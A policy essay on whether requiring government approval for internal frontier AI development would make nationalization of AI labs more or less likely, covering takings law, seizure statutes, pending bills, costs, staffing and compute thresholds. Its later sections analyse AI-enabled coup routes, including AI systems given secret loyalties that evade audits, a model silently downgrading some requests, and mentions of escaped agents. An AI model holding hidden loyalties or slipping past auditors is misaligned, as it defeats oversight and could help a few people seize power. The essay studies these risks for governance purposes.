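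Courts today rely most on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion. Jackson thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against what Congress wants. A president who seized an AI lab by executive order would be in the second or third situation. The June order against Anthropic had a stronger legal basis because it relied on a statute.

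Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948, one of the two seizure laws available in 1952, is still in force. It lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces and take possession of a plant whose owner refuses to fill them. The government must pay fair compensation. The section covers "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized for military use, and the government may run the plant only to produce them. An AI model doesn't clearly fit that description, and a lab's general research fits it even less well, so Section 18 would be a risky basis for taking over a whole company.

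Congress could remove most of these doubts by passing a new law, which need not transfer ownership. President Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 under an act passed the year before, and Congress then guaranteed the owners a yearly payment based on their recent earnings. The government returned the railways in 1920. A similar law for AI would give the government full control of the labs for a few years.

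### What the government would have to pay for

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation", which usually means the market price. Congress would probably violate this rule if it ordered companies to hand over shares without payment. Cato Institute (2026) makes that objection to Sanders's bill, citing the legal scholar Ilya Somin. The objection wouldn't apply if Congress paid just compensation, because the amendment doesn't forbid nationalization itself.

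Regulation is different, because the government can greatly reduce what a property is worth and owe nothing. The main test comes from *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. New York City* (1978). The owners of Grand Central Terminal wanted to build an office tower of more than 50 storeys above it, and the city refused because the station was a protected landmark. The Supreme Court held that the city didn't have to pay. It considered three factors:

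- How much does the rule cost the owner?
- How far does it upset expectations on which the owner reasonably invested?
- What kind of government action is it? A physical takeover looks more like a taking than a general rule that serves the public.

An AI company that was refused permission for an internal model would have a weak case on all three. It could still sell its existing models, much as the railway could still run its station. Its investors have known for years that regulation might come, and Anthropic asked for some. A lab would have a stronger case if the government permanently banned its main business. But the Court said in *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992) that owners of property other than land should expect that new rules might make it worthless.

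The government can also gain access to a company's secrets this way. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Court accepted that trade secrets are property, and model weights would probably count as trade secrets. But the Court found no taking where a pesticide maker handed over data to get a government registration and knew beforehand how officials could use it. Lawmakers could write a similar condition into an approval law for AI.

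Together, these rules make control far cheaper than ownership. The government has to pay for a company's shares, but it usually pays nothing when it refuses a company permission. A government that wants to save money would therefore prefer to control AI companies through regulation, even if it had the votes to buy them.

### The soft nationalization forecast

Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, reached a similar conclusion in 2024, starting from politics. They expected officials to gain powers over the leading labs gradually as national security worries grew, a process they called soft nationalization. They were responding to predictions of a new Manhattan Project, in which the US government would merge those labs into one state programme.

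Cheng and Katzke thought an outright takeover unlikely for several reasons. American policymakers generally believe that private competition produces innovation. Companies such as Google and Microsoft were worth more than $1 trillion each, and their AI work was closely tied to the rest of their business. A takeover would also provoke enormous legal and political resistance. The government could meet most of its security needs without owning the companies, so they expected it to choose ownership only as a last resort.

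They listed thirteen sets of policy levers in four groups. By December 2026 the government had used some of them:

| Group | Levers on the list | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Management | Oversight, direct management, joint government projects | Voluntary review of new models; no public sign of officials managing a lab |
| Operations | Limits on development, customers, uses and computing power | Temporary limits on who could use three models; no federal limit on training |
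| Security | Rules for staff, research secrecy, cybersecurity and containment | Foreign employees of Anthropic cut off from two models; voluntary promises on containment |
| Finance | Government shareholdings, special taxes or profit rules | Talk of stakes in the labs; a share of chip sales to China |

Cheng and Katzke correctly predicted that government control would come long before ownership, and that officials would combine several existing powers. But they expected pressure to build over years, whereas the June restrictions took effect within hours and lasted 18 days. They also expected the US government to avoid anything that held back American research, yet the June order stopped some of Anthropic's own researchers from using its best models.

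The forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because a list of thirteen levers with no dates or probabilities would fit almost any government action short of a takeover. Its most useful claim is that ownership would add little that the government wants, and nothing has contradicted it so far. That claim could fail if officials came to believe that one company was about to build a system more powerful than any army. The legal and financial obstacles would then look small to them, and Congress can pass a law quickly in an emergency.

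The Cairo Review updates the forecast to reflect the events of 2026. It expects the government first to demand information, then to require permission for some work, and then to draw the labs into classified projects and military supply. The government would nationalize them outright only if those steps failed or a crisis intervened. The Review also expects improvised responses to crises to matter more than legislation. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* describes an early example, in which the White House steered the release of Mythos without any specific legal authority. Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request at the time.

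### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, links approval to nationalization more directly than most proposals. It would set up a Department of Energy programme to test advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. A company that released a system without complying would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

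The bill requires a company to cooperate with the testing before it releases a system, but doesn't require the system to pass. As Kwon and Casper point out, the enforcement provisions apply only when a company releases a system externally, however capable or risky its internal systems are. This is odd, because the bill directs officials to test for scheming and loss of control, which could happen inside a lab before any release.

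The text tasks the programme with developing options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. Officials would only prepare these options, and Congress would have to act on them, so the text wouldn't itself authorize a takeover. The same phrase appears in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, and The Cairo Review interprets its use there as an early sign of contingency planning.

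Hawley doesn't seem to want the government to own AI companies. He said Trump's plan for equity stakes would "combine the worst of the big bureaucrats with the Big Tech monopolist", according to Saunders in *AIPolitics 21*. At least a dozen Republican offices had also come out against the plan by mid-June. Still, the bill would give one department the labs' weights and knowledge of how their systems behave, and instruct it to consider nationalizing the labs. A later government that wanted a takeover could use what the department already had.

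### Cost and data centres

Buying the leading labs would be very expensive. Saunders values SpaceX, which owns xAI, at about $1.77 trillion when it sold shares to the public in June 2026, and the companies then listing or preparing to list at more than $3 trillion together. Half of that would be over $1.5 trillion, roughly a fifth of annual federal spending. The government could leave out SpaceX's rockets and satellites, which account for part of its value. But OpenAI was reportedly losing more than a dollar for every dollar it earned, and a new owner would take on those losses.

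The price of nationalizing an AI company could fall if investors turned away. The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) that the government should step in if that happens. The US government took over the insurer AIG in much this way during the 2008 financial crisis. A rescue also avoids most of the legal trouble, because owners facing bankruptcy have a reason to agree to a takeover.

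A lab is of little use without its data centres, which often belong to a supplier such as Amazon. The government would need those suppliers to cooperate, or would have to take over their data centres too. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard compares the labs to heavy industry because they depend on land, power supplies and vast numbers of chips. This makes a takeover easier in one respect, because physical assets would remain even if staff resigned, and governments have long experience of redirecting physical production.

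Keeping the data centres going would be harder. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, pointed out in remarks quoted by Willison (2026) that investors are building for a worldwide market. Labs also earn back much of a model's cost in the first few months after release. If a state-owned lab served only government agencies and approved companies, taxpayers would have to replace most of that income. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The government has no business in AI* predicts that politicians would add local favours and hiring rules that make public data centres slower and more expensive to build. This is plausible, but it matters less if the government takes over existing data centres.

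### Staff who can resign

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks staffing is the main obstacle to nationalizing AI labs. In a blog post the morning after the June order, he argued that the government couldn't take them over because the federal personnel system isn't capable of running a frontier lab. Saunders, who summarizes the post, also lists Cowen's other reasons for doubting state power over AI companies: a rule limiting a model to American citizens is easy to evade, the labs depend on foreign researchers, and Chinese open models keep improving whatever Washington does to Anthropic. Cowen expected such confrontations to recur and to weaken both sides each time. In a column for The Free Press, he warned that the order could cripple AI progress and disclosed that he sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Board.

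The law gives staff a good deal of protection against being forced to stay. The Defense Production Act excludes employment contracts from its priority orders, and the Constitution forbids forced labour, so researchers could leave. They could join other labs, as the Nobel laureate John Jumper did when he left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026, one of several senior departures that Fortune described. But moves between American labs only show that researchers will leave for better work. If the government took over every leading lab at once, those who left would have to choose between smaller companies, universities, other countries or another career.

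Some employees would probably leave on principle. In early 2026, 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter opposing certain military uses of their work, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. Others want the government more involved. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that about 1,337 employees of AI companies had asked Washington to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, though that doesn't mean they would agree to work for the state.

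Foreign researchers would be the hardest to keep. After the June order, an OpenAI employee warned that colleagues on visas might soon lose access to internal models and be unable to do their jobs. The blog thezvi collected such reactions, including a comparison with Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist whom the United States deported in 1955 and who later led China's missile programme. A nationalized lab that required security clearances would probably exclude many more people than the June order did.

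The government could partly avoid the personnel problem Cowen raises by not employing the staff directly. It owns the nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, but a contractor runs it and hires the scientists outside the civil service. The steel companies' presidents also kept running their companies after the 1952 seizure. A nationalized lab could keep its managers and pay scales if Congress accepted spending public money on engineers who earn many times a senator's salary. But this would do little to keep employees who objected to government ownership.

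The AI commentator Andrew Curran replied to Cowen that automated research would remove the need for the staff. If AI systems can design, train and test their successors, a government would need only the weights, the chips and a small team it trusted. But Claude led only about a quarter of Anthropic's model research in September 2026, so most of the work would still stop if most researchers resigned. The last tasks that people hand over to AI may also include the ones a government team would do worst, such as deciding whether a new model is safe to use.

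Curran's argument still matters because it implies that the staff's power to resign protects a lab only temporarily. That protection weakens as AI research is automated, which is also when a government would most want the labs. Someone who opposes state ownership therefore can't rely on Cowen's objection for long, and may have a reason to favour keeping people in charge of the research.

### Positions on public ownership

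Supporters of nationalization usually start by arguing that AI is dangerous and that few people control it. The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't own. He argues that the public can't see inside the labs and has to guess whether their staff's warnings of extinction are sincere or meant to attract investors. He also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic under which regulators could block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. He reads this as permission to cause any lesser harm. That is unfair, since a threshold for blocking a release doesn't excuse a company from other laws, but it is reasonable to ask why a company should help set the threshold.

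In May 2026, the economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett made a more limited case for nationalizing parts of the industry. They compare AI with nuclear power, which states control because it can produce energy or weapons. They also worry that a few companies will turn economic power into political power. They argue that public money paid for much of the early research and that the public's data trained the models, so the public should receive a dividend.

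The columnist Vikram Khanna (2026) argues against nationalization in *Who should own AI?*. Officials can fence off and inspect uranium, he says, but AI is code and knowledge that has already spread across borders. Khanna divides the industry into frontier models, infrastructure and applications, and accepts that the case for nationalizing AI because it is dangerous has some force for frontier models. Even there, he expects state ownership to produce slower and less capable AI, and he prefers the state to act as a referee. Supporters of nationalization could reply that slower progress is one of their aims. Khanna's point about AI's spread is harder to answer, because owning three or four labs wouldn't give the government control over models that anyone can download.

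In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, rejects even small government stakes in AI companies. He uses "soft" nationalization to mean equity stakes and profit sharing, a narrower meaning than Cheng and Katzke's. Thierer argues that markets reveal which ideas work by letting many firms try, and that a government with shares in some firms would have to decide which ones deserve support. That conflict of interest is real, and it would be worse if the same government also decided which companies' models could go ahead. Thierer would rather use broad taxes or general regulation to address the concerns behind these proposals.

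Fairness is the weakest reason for the state to own a lab, because a tax could pay for the same dividend without giving officials a say in research. Danger is a stronger reason, but addressing it mainly requires someone outside the company who can see what is happening and stop it, which an approval requirement could also provide. Nationalization has a distinct advantage only if private owners would defy or evade any regulator. The case for it also assumes that the people who run the state would use the technology better than the present owners. If they didn't, public ownership could help a few people seize power.

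### What an internal gate adds

An internal gate would give the government some of what it needs for a takeover. Officials who approve training runs and internal models would learn which systems matter, where the weights are and which employees the work depends on. Reviewers or auditors inside the labs would also know the computer systems. The courts would probably let the government send them in without compensating the company. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a rule letting union organisers onto farms was a taking, but it made an exception for reasonable health and safety inspections required as a condition of a permit.

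This knowledge would help most with control and access. It would help less with ownership, since Congress would still have to find the money and the staff could still leave. A government that seized a lab today might not know what it had taken or how to keep it secure, and this knowledge would deal with that problem.

The legal effect depends on how Congress writes the law. Under Jackson's approach, a president who refuses or revokes permission under an approval statute has the strongest kind of authority. If the statute also mentions emergency operation or "other measures", government lawyers could use those words to argue for seizure. If it lists the remedies and leaves seizure out, the companies could argue that Congress considered the problem and chose milder remedies. A similar argument helped the steel companies in 1952. An approval law written this way could make a takeover by executive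 order harder to defend than it is now.

A gate might also make the government less eager to take over. Cowen trusts private companies with strong AI more than any government, but he wrote on Marginal Revolution in March 2026 that a government with no say "will lunge and take over the whole thing". He therefore wanted lasting forms of interference that are somewhat useful for safety and give officials some control, but not too much. The Cairo Review supports part of this reasoning. One of the four triggers it lists for deeper state control is the government learning too late of a big training run or a jump in capability. An internal gate addresses that trigger directly, but it does nothing about two of the others, a Chinese breakthrough and the military's growing dependence on the models.

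There is little evidence that requiring government approval makes nationalization less likely. Aviation and medicine have long stayed private under approval regimes, but Washington may never have wanted to own those industries. The government restricted Anthropic's models despite the promise of early access in Executive Order 14409, but the voluntary review had barely begun, so this was hardly a fair test. Still, it suggests that officials who think a model is dangerous will want the power to stop it as well as access to it.

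Requiring government approval for internal AI development makes it easier for officials to take over a lab but gives them less reason to. On balance, it probably makes nationalization through purchase less likely, because a government that can already stop the work and see the models gains little by paying trillions of dollars for the shares. Taking control without ownership usually doesn't require that payment, so the expense wouldn't deter officials.

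## Would leaving internal AI ungated concentrate power even more?

If the government can't block a lab's research, the lab's executives decide which systems to build, who inside the company may use them, and for what. Anyone who fears state control therefore has to compare it with private control. Some researchers think private control could end just as badly, possibly with the overthrow of an elected government.

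*Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) argues that states still matter, but private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI, such as how quickly it advances and with what safeguards. There are very few such firms. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supplied 88% of the language-model services that businesses build into their own software.

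Federal checks on these firms were weak in late 2026. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes the leading companies as creating a national structure to govern themselves. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the White House commitment of 29 September gave no public authority the job of receiving reports or imposing sanctions.

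### An advance that nobody outside would notice

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) explains how a company could come to rival a state without outsiders knowing. The paper comes from Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers. The process starts when AI systems can do much of a company's AI research. These systems find better training methods, which produce a more capable model that then takes over the research. Researchers call a very fast version of this cycle an intelligence explosion. If the gains come from software alone, the company doesn't need to buy unusual numbers of chips or build new data centres, so outsiders wouldn't see the signs they have relied on.

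Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, so a company can train an equally good model a year later with a third of the computing power. Suppose AI systems doing research raise that yearly factor from 3 to 9. The company then makes a normal year's progress in six months, since $9^{1/2} = 3$. Doubling the speed would hardly let a company rival a state, so the argument depends on the cycle repeating, with each generation of AI speeding up work on the next.

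A company that got that far would have an enormous AI workforce running around the clock, and could outcompete firms staffed by people in almost any industry. It might also have cyberweapons and intelligence analysis of the kind that only states have had, with no elections or constitution to limit their use. Regulators might be too slow to respond, and unions would have little leverage over a company with few human workers.

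All this probably couldn't stay secret. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI, said in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025) that a lab couldn't tell its whole staff about a coup and expect them to keep quiet. Rivals are another check. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) found the top companies within a few months of each other in capability, but warned that an intelligence explosion could end that near-parity. Both checks would weaken as AI takes over the research, most of which people still do. Outsiders know how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads because Anthropic chose to report it.

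Secrecy would be a problem under public ownership too. Stix and colleagues note that many of their concerns would remain if the labs merged with a government project.

### Three routes to a coup

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize control of a state. Coups have always needed people to carry them out, and those people can refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. AI that could replace soldiers, civil servants and engineers would remove this check on coups.

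Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three dangers:

- Exclusive access. A few people have AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking or designing weapons. They could use it to take over military robots or to build their own weapons in automated factories.
- Loyalty to one person. An institution replaces its staff with AI systems that obey its leader, even when an order is illegal.
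- Hidden loyalty. An AI system appears to serve its owner but secretly serves someone else. If it does AI research, it can build the same loyalty into its successors, some of which may end up running military equipment.

Each route is open to company executives and to officials.

| | A company executive | An official |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive access | Demands unmonitored use of the newest model, on grounds of productivity | Demands the same, on grounds of national security |
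| Loyalty to one person | Replaces employees with AI that follows any instruction | Has military AI designed to obey the head of state |
| Hidden loyalty | Orders the company's research AI to insert it | Gets someone inside a lab or state project to insert it |

Executives are more likely than a president to give AI models hidden loyalties because they control how the models are built. Davidson told AXRP that a president has less need for secrecy, since he can openly argue that military AI should obey the commander-in-chief.

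Companies have rarely staged coups. Davidson's main historical example is a fruit company that arranged one in a poor country, and he knew of no weapons maker that had turned against its own government. Weapons makers depend on soldiers to use their products, and any large army has several suppliers. Those limits would disappear if one lab's AI designed and operated most of the weapons. Even then, an army would probably use hundreds of different AI systems and check them for sabotage, so a plotter might not control enough of them.

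The full scenarios require AI well beyond what existed when Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar wrote, and armies that use machines for much of their fighting. Some of the components have since appeared. *why formation research is working on secret loyalties* reports that researchers have built the first test models with secret loyalties. *mythos and ai enabled coups*, a forum post from May 2026, argues that Claude Mythos makes some routes more plausible because targeted disruption could now take fewer people, but the ability to cause disruption is still far short of the ability to govern a country.

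Davidson put the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nonplus estimates a 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. That figure assumes superintelligence arrives this century and AI systems reliably do what their controllers want. Most of the risk involves a head of government, while scenarios involving a company leader add up to about 8%. These are largely gut estimates, and the post comes from Forethought's newsletter, so it isn't an independent check on Davidson's estimate.

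The reasoning behind the 8% is more useful than the number. According to nonplus, a company's own government is an obstacle to it, because officials would notice the company's growing power and could act against it. This supports a gate, because Stix and colleagues expect that without one, the government might not see this happening. But nonplus considers heads of government the larger danger, and a gate would give them more power. One of the two largest routes on the list is a democratic leader teaming up with a leading AI company, and an approval process would bring the leader's staff and the company's into regular contact.

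### How a gate changes each route

An internal gate would probably help most against hidden loyalties in AI models. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn that an army's checks may come too late if the lab's own research models already have such a loyalty and can help later models pass those checks. A release gate may come too late for the same reason. An internal gate could require auditors to examine a model's weights, training data and code before the model starts doing AI research.

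The audit could still fail if the company's AI is better at hiding a loyalty than the auditors' AI is at finding it. Davidson suggested that labs send a copy of their weights to a safe place, where others could test them years later with better methods. An executive who had inserted a loyalty would then risk discovery long after the AI passed the audit. The review would also need to prevent reviewers from changing the weights, or an official could insert a loyalty during it.

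Requiring approval has a mixed effect on exclusive access. A lab that must apply for permission can't legally keep its best model secret from the government, but the reviewers may then get to use it. Executive Order 14409 offers officials early access, and an internal gate could move that access to a stage when nobody outside the lab has anything comparable. Forethought recommends sharing dangerous capabilities with several independent groups, including auditors and both branches of government, and having more than one of them monitor how the capabilities are used.

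A gate could also narrow access inside the company. Officials worried about theft might let only a dozen cleared employees use a new research model. Fewer people could then notice if an executive misused it, so a rule meant to prevent theft could make a coup easier. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want employees and auditors to have access to the strongest research models for this reason.

A gate could guard against AI systems being loyal to one person by requiring a lab's internal systems to follow the law, keep logs and refuse to help anyone get around security. These rules would restrain a lab executive but not a president, who could ask for military models without them in return for approval. Davidson said in 2025 that no explicit check stopped the executive branch from demanding models without guardrails, and that companies might be in a weak position to refuse. Anthropic refused some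 of the Pentagon's demands the following year, but a lab waiting for permission to continue its research would find it harder to refuse.

A gate might also reduce the number of labs. Smaller ones might not be able to afford to comply, or officials might decide a single secure project is easier to supervise. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* describes a scenario in which the US government merges all American AI development into one "Project Fortress" because it fears China will overtake the US.

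Merging the labs into one project could reduce racing and make models harder to steal, but the labs could no longer check each other's models for hidden loyalties. An army would also lose the option of letting one lab's AI operate a robot while another lab's AI can shut it down. Outsiders might lack the skill to audit the single project, and one flaw could affect every system the government uses. Davidson thought a very carefully designed central project could be safer than the situation in 2025, but that several regulated labs would be safer still.

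Not all of these researchers think prior approval is necessary. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list it as one way to spread authority, but single out contracts between governments and companies as particularly promising. Stix and colleagues recommend that companies tell selected officials about a model before using it internally, without having to wait for permission. A duty to disclose could expose a secret project almost as well as an approval requirement, while giving officials less power to abuse. Requiring approval adds the most if AI advances too fast for a government order to stop it in time.

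### A comparison with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, without a gate there is a 4% chance that company leaders use AI to seize power and a 1% chance that officials do. A gate cuts the chance of private abuse to 2% but raises the chance of state abuse to 2%. Private abuse counts as 100 units of harm, and the expected harm from each kind of abuse is its harm multiplied by its chance.

| | Private abuse | State abuse | Expected harm if both are equally bad | Expected harm if state abuse is three times as bad |
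|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 4% | 1% | 5 | 7 |
| Gate | 2% | 2% | 4 | 8 |
| Gate with stricter limits on officials | 2% | 1.5% | 3.5 | 6.5 |

The ordinary gate lowers private risk by 2 and raises state risk by 1. The break-even point is the fall divided by the rise, so the gate helps only if state abuse is less than twice as bad as private abuse. It helps if the two are equally bad and hurts if state abuse is three times as bad. Stricter limits on officials halve the rise in state risk, which moves the break-even point to four times as bad.

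No source gives reliable values for these numbers, and the design of the gate affects both risks. A gate with weak auditors might barely reduce the risk of private abuse, while one run by an intelligence agency might raise the risk of state abuse by much more than a percentage point. The calculation shows that someone can reasonably oppose a badly designed gate even if they believe the private danger is larger, but it can't show whether a gate is a good idea.

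The relative harm is also hard to judge. A company executive who overthrew a government would then command its police and army, so a successful coup might have much the same result whoever started it. Lesser abuses differ more, because a government can use AI to watch its critics and then prosecute them, which a company can't do by itself.

### Consolidation on both sides

Private and state power can grow together, although the table presents them as a trade-off. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), published during the June restrictions, argues that export controls and limited releases concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies at the same time. The Center blames Anthropic as well as the government. When Fable 5 launched, it silently passed requests to a weaker model if they looked like attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers.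 Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible two days later.

The Stimson Center accepts that restricting Mythos temporarily may have been right, but it expects other models to catch up soon, so restrictions would gain little time. It would rather governments and companies fix software flaws faster, strengthen important computer systems and support open models.

This argument is stronger against limits on release than against an internal gate. The public can't use an internal model whether or not a gate exists, and openness doesn't help against a system its owner keeps secret. Stronger defences would still make it harder for anyone with exclusive access to hack an army or a ministry, but they would do less against a hidden loyalty inside the army's own systems.

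### Elections and armies

No chief executive has an elected government's claim to make decisions about internal AI. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes voting as a way for people to keep a government's goals in line with their own, since they can remove leaders who act against them. The public cannot vote out a company's board.

The same paper notes that those in power can restrict the people in turn, for instance by limiting free speech, and that AI could make this easier. A government also has prisons, police and an army. Forethought acknowledges that AI could remove internal checks in companies too, but considers the problem unique in government because of a government's size and monopoly on the legitimate use of violence. Elections are also a slow remedy, since they come years apart and an intelligence explosion might take months. Voters also can't punish a misuse of AI that the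 government has classified.

Democratic legitimacy is a good reason to let a government stop dangerous private work, but a much weaker reason to let the same officials use the models in secret. Voters can hold officials to account only for what they can see.

### Limits on the government's own use

Rules for AI companies do little to control how a government uses a model once it has one. Forethought points out that companies struggle to police this use because contracts often forbid them to keep records of it. In the United States, only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, and the department could withdraw it at any time.

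Forethought's proposals address both the AI systems and the people who command them:

- Government AI should be trained to follow the law as well as instructions, or at least to refuse to help overthrow the constitutional order.
- No single person should be able to command too many autonomous weapons. Large operations could need several people's consent, and technical limits could make the weapons harder to use at home.
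- Agencies should log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, with automatic warnings to a court or congressional committee when something looks suspicious.
- Whistleblowers in national security agencies should be free to speak to Congress, and Congress's audit office should have the capacity to inspect these systems.
- Any state-led AI project should have outside audits and a board on which several groups share power.

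Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar would add that armies should use AI from several independent labs. A gate that merged the labs would make this impossible.

Some of the rules would be hard to write, because authorities may disagree about what the law requires in a constitutional crisis, and an AI system trained to defer to one committee would give that committee the means to stage a coup. Safeguards could also slow the government's adoption of AI while rival countries move ahead, a risk that Forethought takes seriously. A determined leader might remove the safeguards, but doing so would alert other people and would be harder if Congress had put them into law.

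Congress could add such rules to the main military and intelligence bills, which it must renew every year. It could also put them in the approval law itself and delay the approval requirement until the rules are in force. Officials would then have to accept limits on their own use of AI before they could decide how companies use it.

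## Can a narrow mandate keep a reviewer from becoming a manager?

Congress could write an approval law with a narrow mandate, which would let officials check only for specific dangers and limit their power to listed activities, grounds and remedies. A reviewer with that mandate decides whether a company may go ahead with its own plan, while a manager decides what the company should work on and which people and machines it should use.

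The wording of a reviewer's mandate could soon matter. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that American AI legislation had largely stalled by late 2026, but that Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 and their leaders want a bill. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) warns that nobody has yet worked out how to slow AI development in practice, and that policymakers may adopt a flawed mechanism if nobody does.

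### Anthropic's draft of a blocking power

Two days before the June order against his company, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a government power to block or deter the release of dangerous models, based on outside testing. He based the proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration. The power would cover four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control of AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

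The Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published with the essay, turns this into something close to a draft law. It would apply to companies that train models with more than $10^{25}$ operations, a measure of the computing power used. The company must also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. In one version, an agency could act only on these violations:

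- The company has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator did not have enough time or access.
- The company's own assessment or the evaluator found that a model, as deployed, poses a significant risk of catastrophe in one of the four areas, even with its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on deploying further models until the company corrects the violation, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. Anthropic offers several safeguards for lawmakers to choose from. They could require the agency to ask a court for each remedy, bar it from acting on its own assessment of a model's risk, or require it to hold equally capable models to the same standards.

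Anthropic has an interest in the result, since it would be subject to this law. But the framework is far more specific about limits on officials than Executive Order 14409 is.

The June proposal was mostly about release, but by November Amodei wanted more. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation with five principles. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, explains that the government could block internal training as well as releases. Capability thresholds would also hold back a model's training or deployment unless its safety and security had improved to match.

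Anthropic's chief executive had gone from backing a gate on releases to backing one on internal development in under six months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), written in September, he explained that AI was speeding up AI research and that OpenAI's escaped agents had alarmed him. A mandate can widen for honest reasons as well as political ones. A law requiring Congress to vote on each addition would at least make the widening visible.

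### What should trigger review?

A trigger determines which work needs permission. If it is vague, officials can claim that almost any project needs their approval, and a company can't safely start work without asking.

| Trigger | What it would miss | How an official could stretch it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Strong models that were cheap to train | Count failed runs or the cost of making training data |
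| Measured capability | Dangers that no test covers | Give the model more time and computing power in the test |
| Company size or spending | A small lab with a powerful model | Demand to review everything the company does |
| Activity inside the company | Work that the company describes as something else | Call ordinary programming AI research |

Lawmakers have often based thresholds on computing power because a company can estimate it before training starts. The EU's AI Act uses a threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, and a Biden-era American export rule used $10^{26}$. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) warned that computing power is an imperfect sign of risk, and that better algorithms would weaken the link between the two over time.

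In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model trained to reason before it answers. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the threshold of $10^{26}$ training operations in a California bill that year, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). An approval requirement with the same threshold would probably not have covered it. Such models also do better when they use more computing power to answer a question, and a count of training operations does not include that computing power.

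A threshold of $10^{25}$ operations would cover more models, but it would also go out of date. Stix and colleagues start from the estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take $10^{25}$ in about 2.1 years, since $3^{2.1} \approx 10$. If AI systems doing research raised the yearly factor to nine, the same drop would take about one year.

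A low threshold also catches many models that nobody is worried about. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Even a hundred models would be a lot of work for an agency that mainly needs to watch a handful.

The count of operations is also open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate artificial training data. They also imagine a covered model that designs a better architecture, which the company then uses to train a new model below the threshold. This raises the question of whether the law should cover the new model because of its origin. Companies have a reason to choose the answers that keep them below the threshold. Officials could use the same uncertainty to claim that a lab they dislike has crossed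 it.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a different measure in November 2026. Labs would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), considers loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. One is that it does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the second stage, in which the model practises tasks such as writing code. A lab could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much better at hacking.

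The result of a direct test for dangerous capabilities depends on how testers run it. *More compute, more capability*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that agents could solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computing power. An official could raise that allowance until a model crossed the threshold, and a company could stop its own test early. The law would therefore need to fix the allowance in advance.

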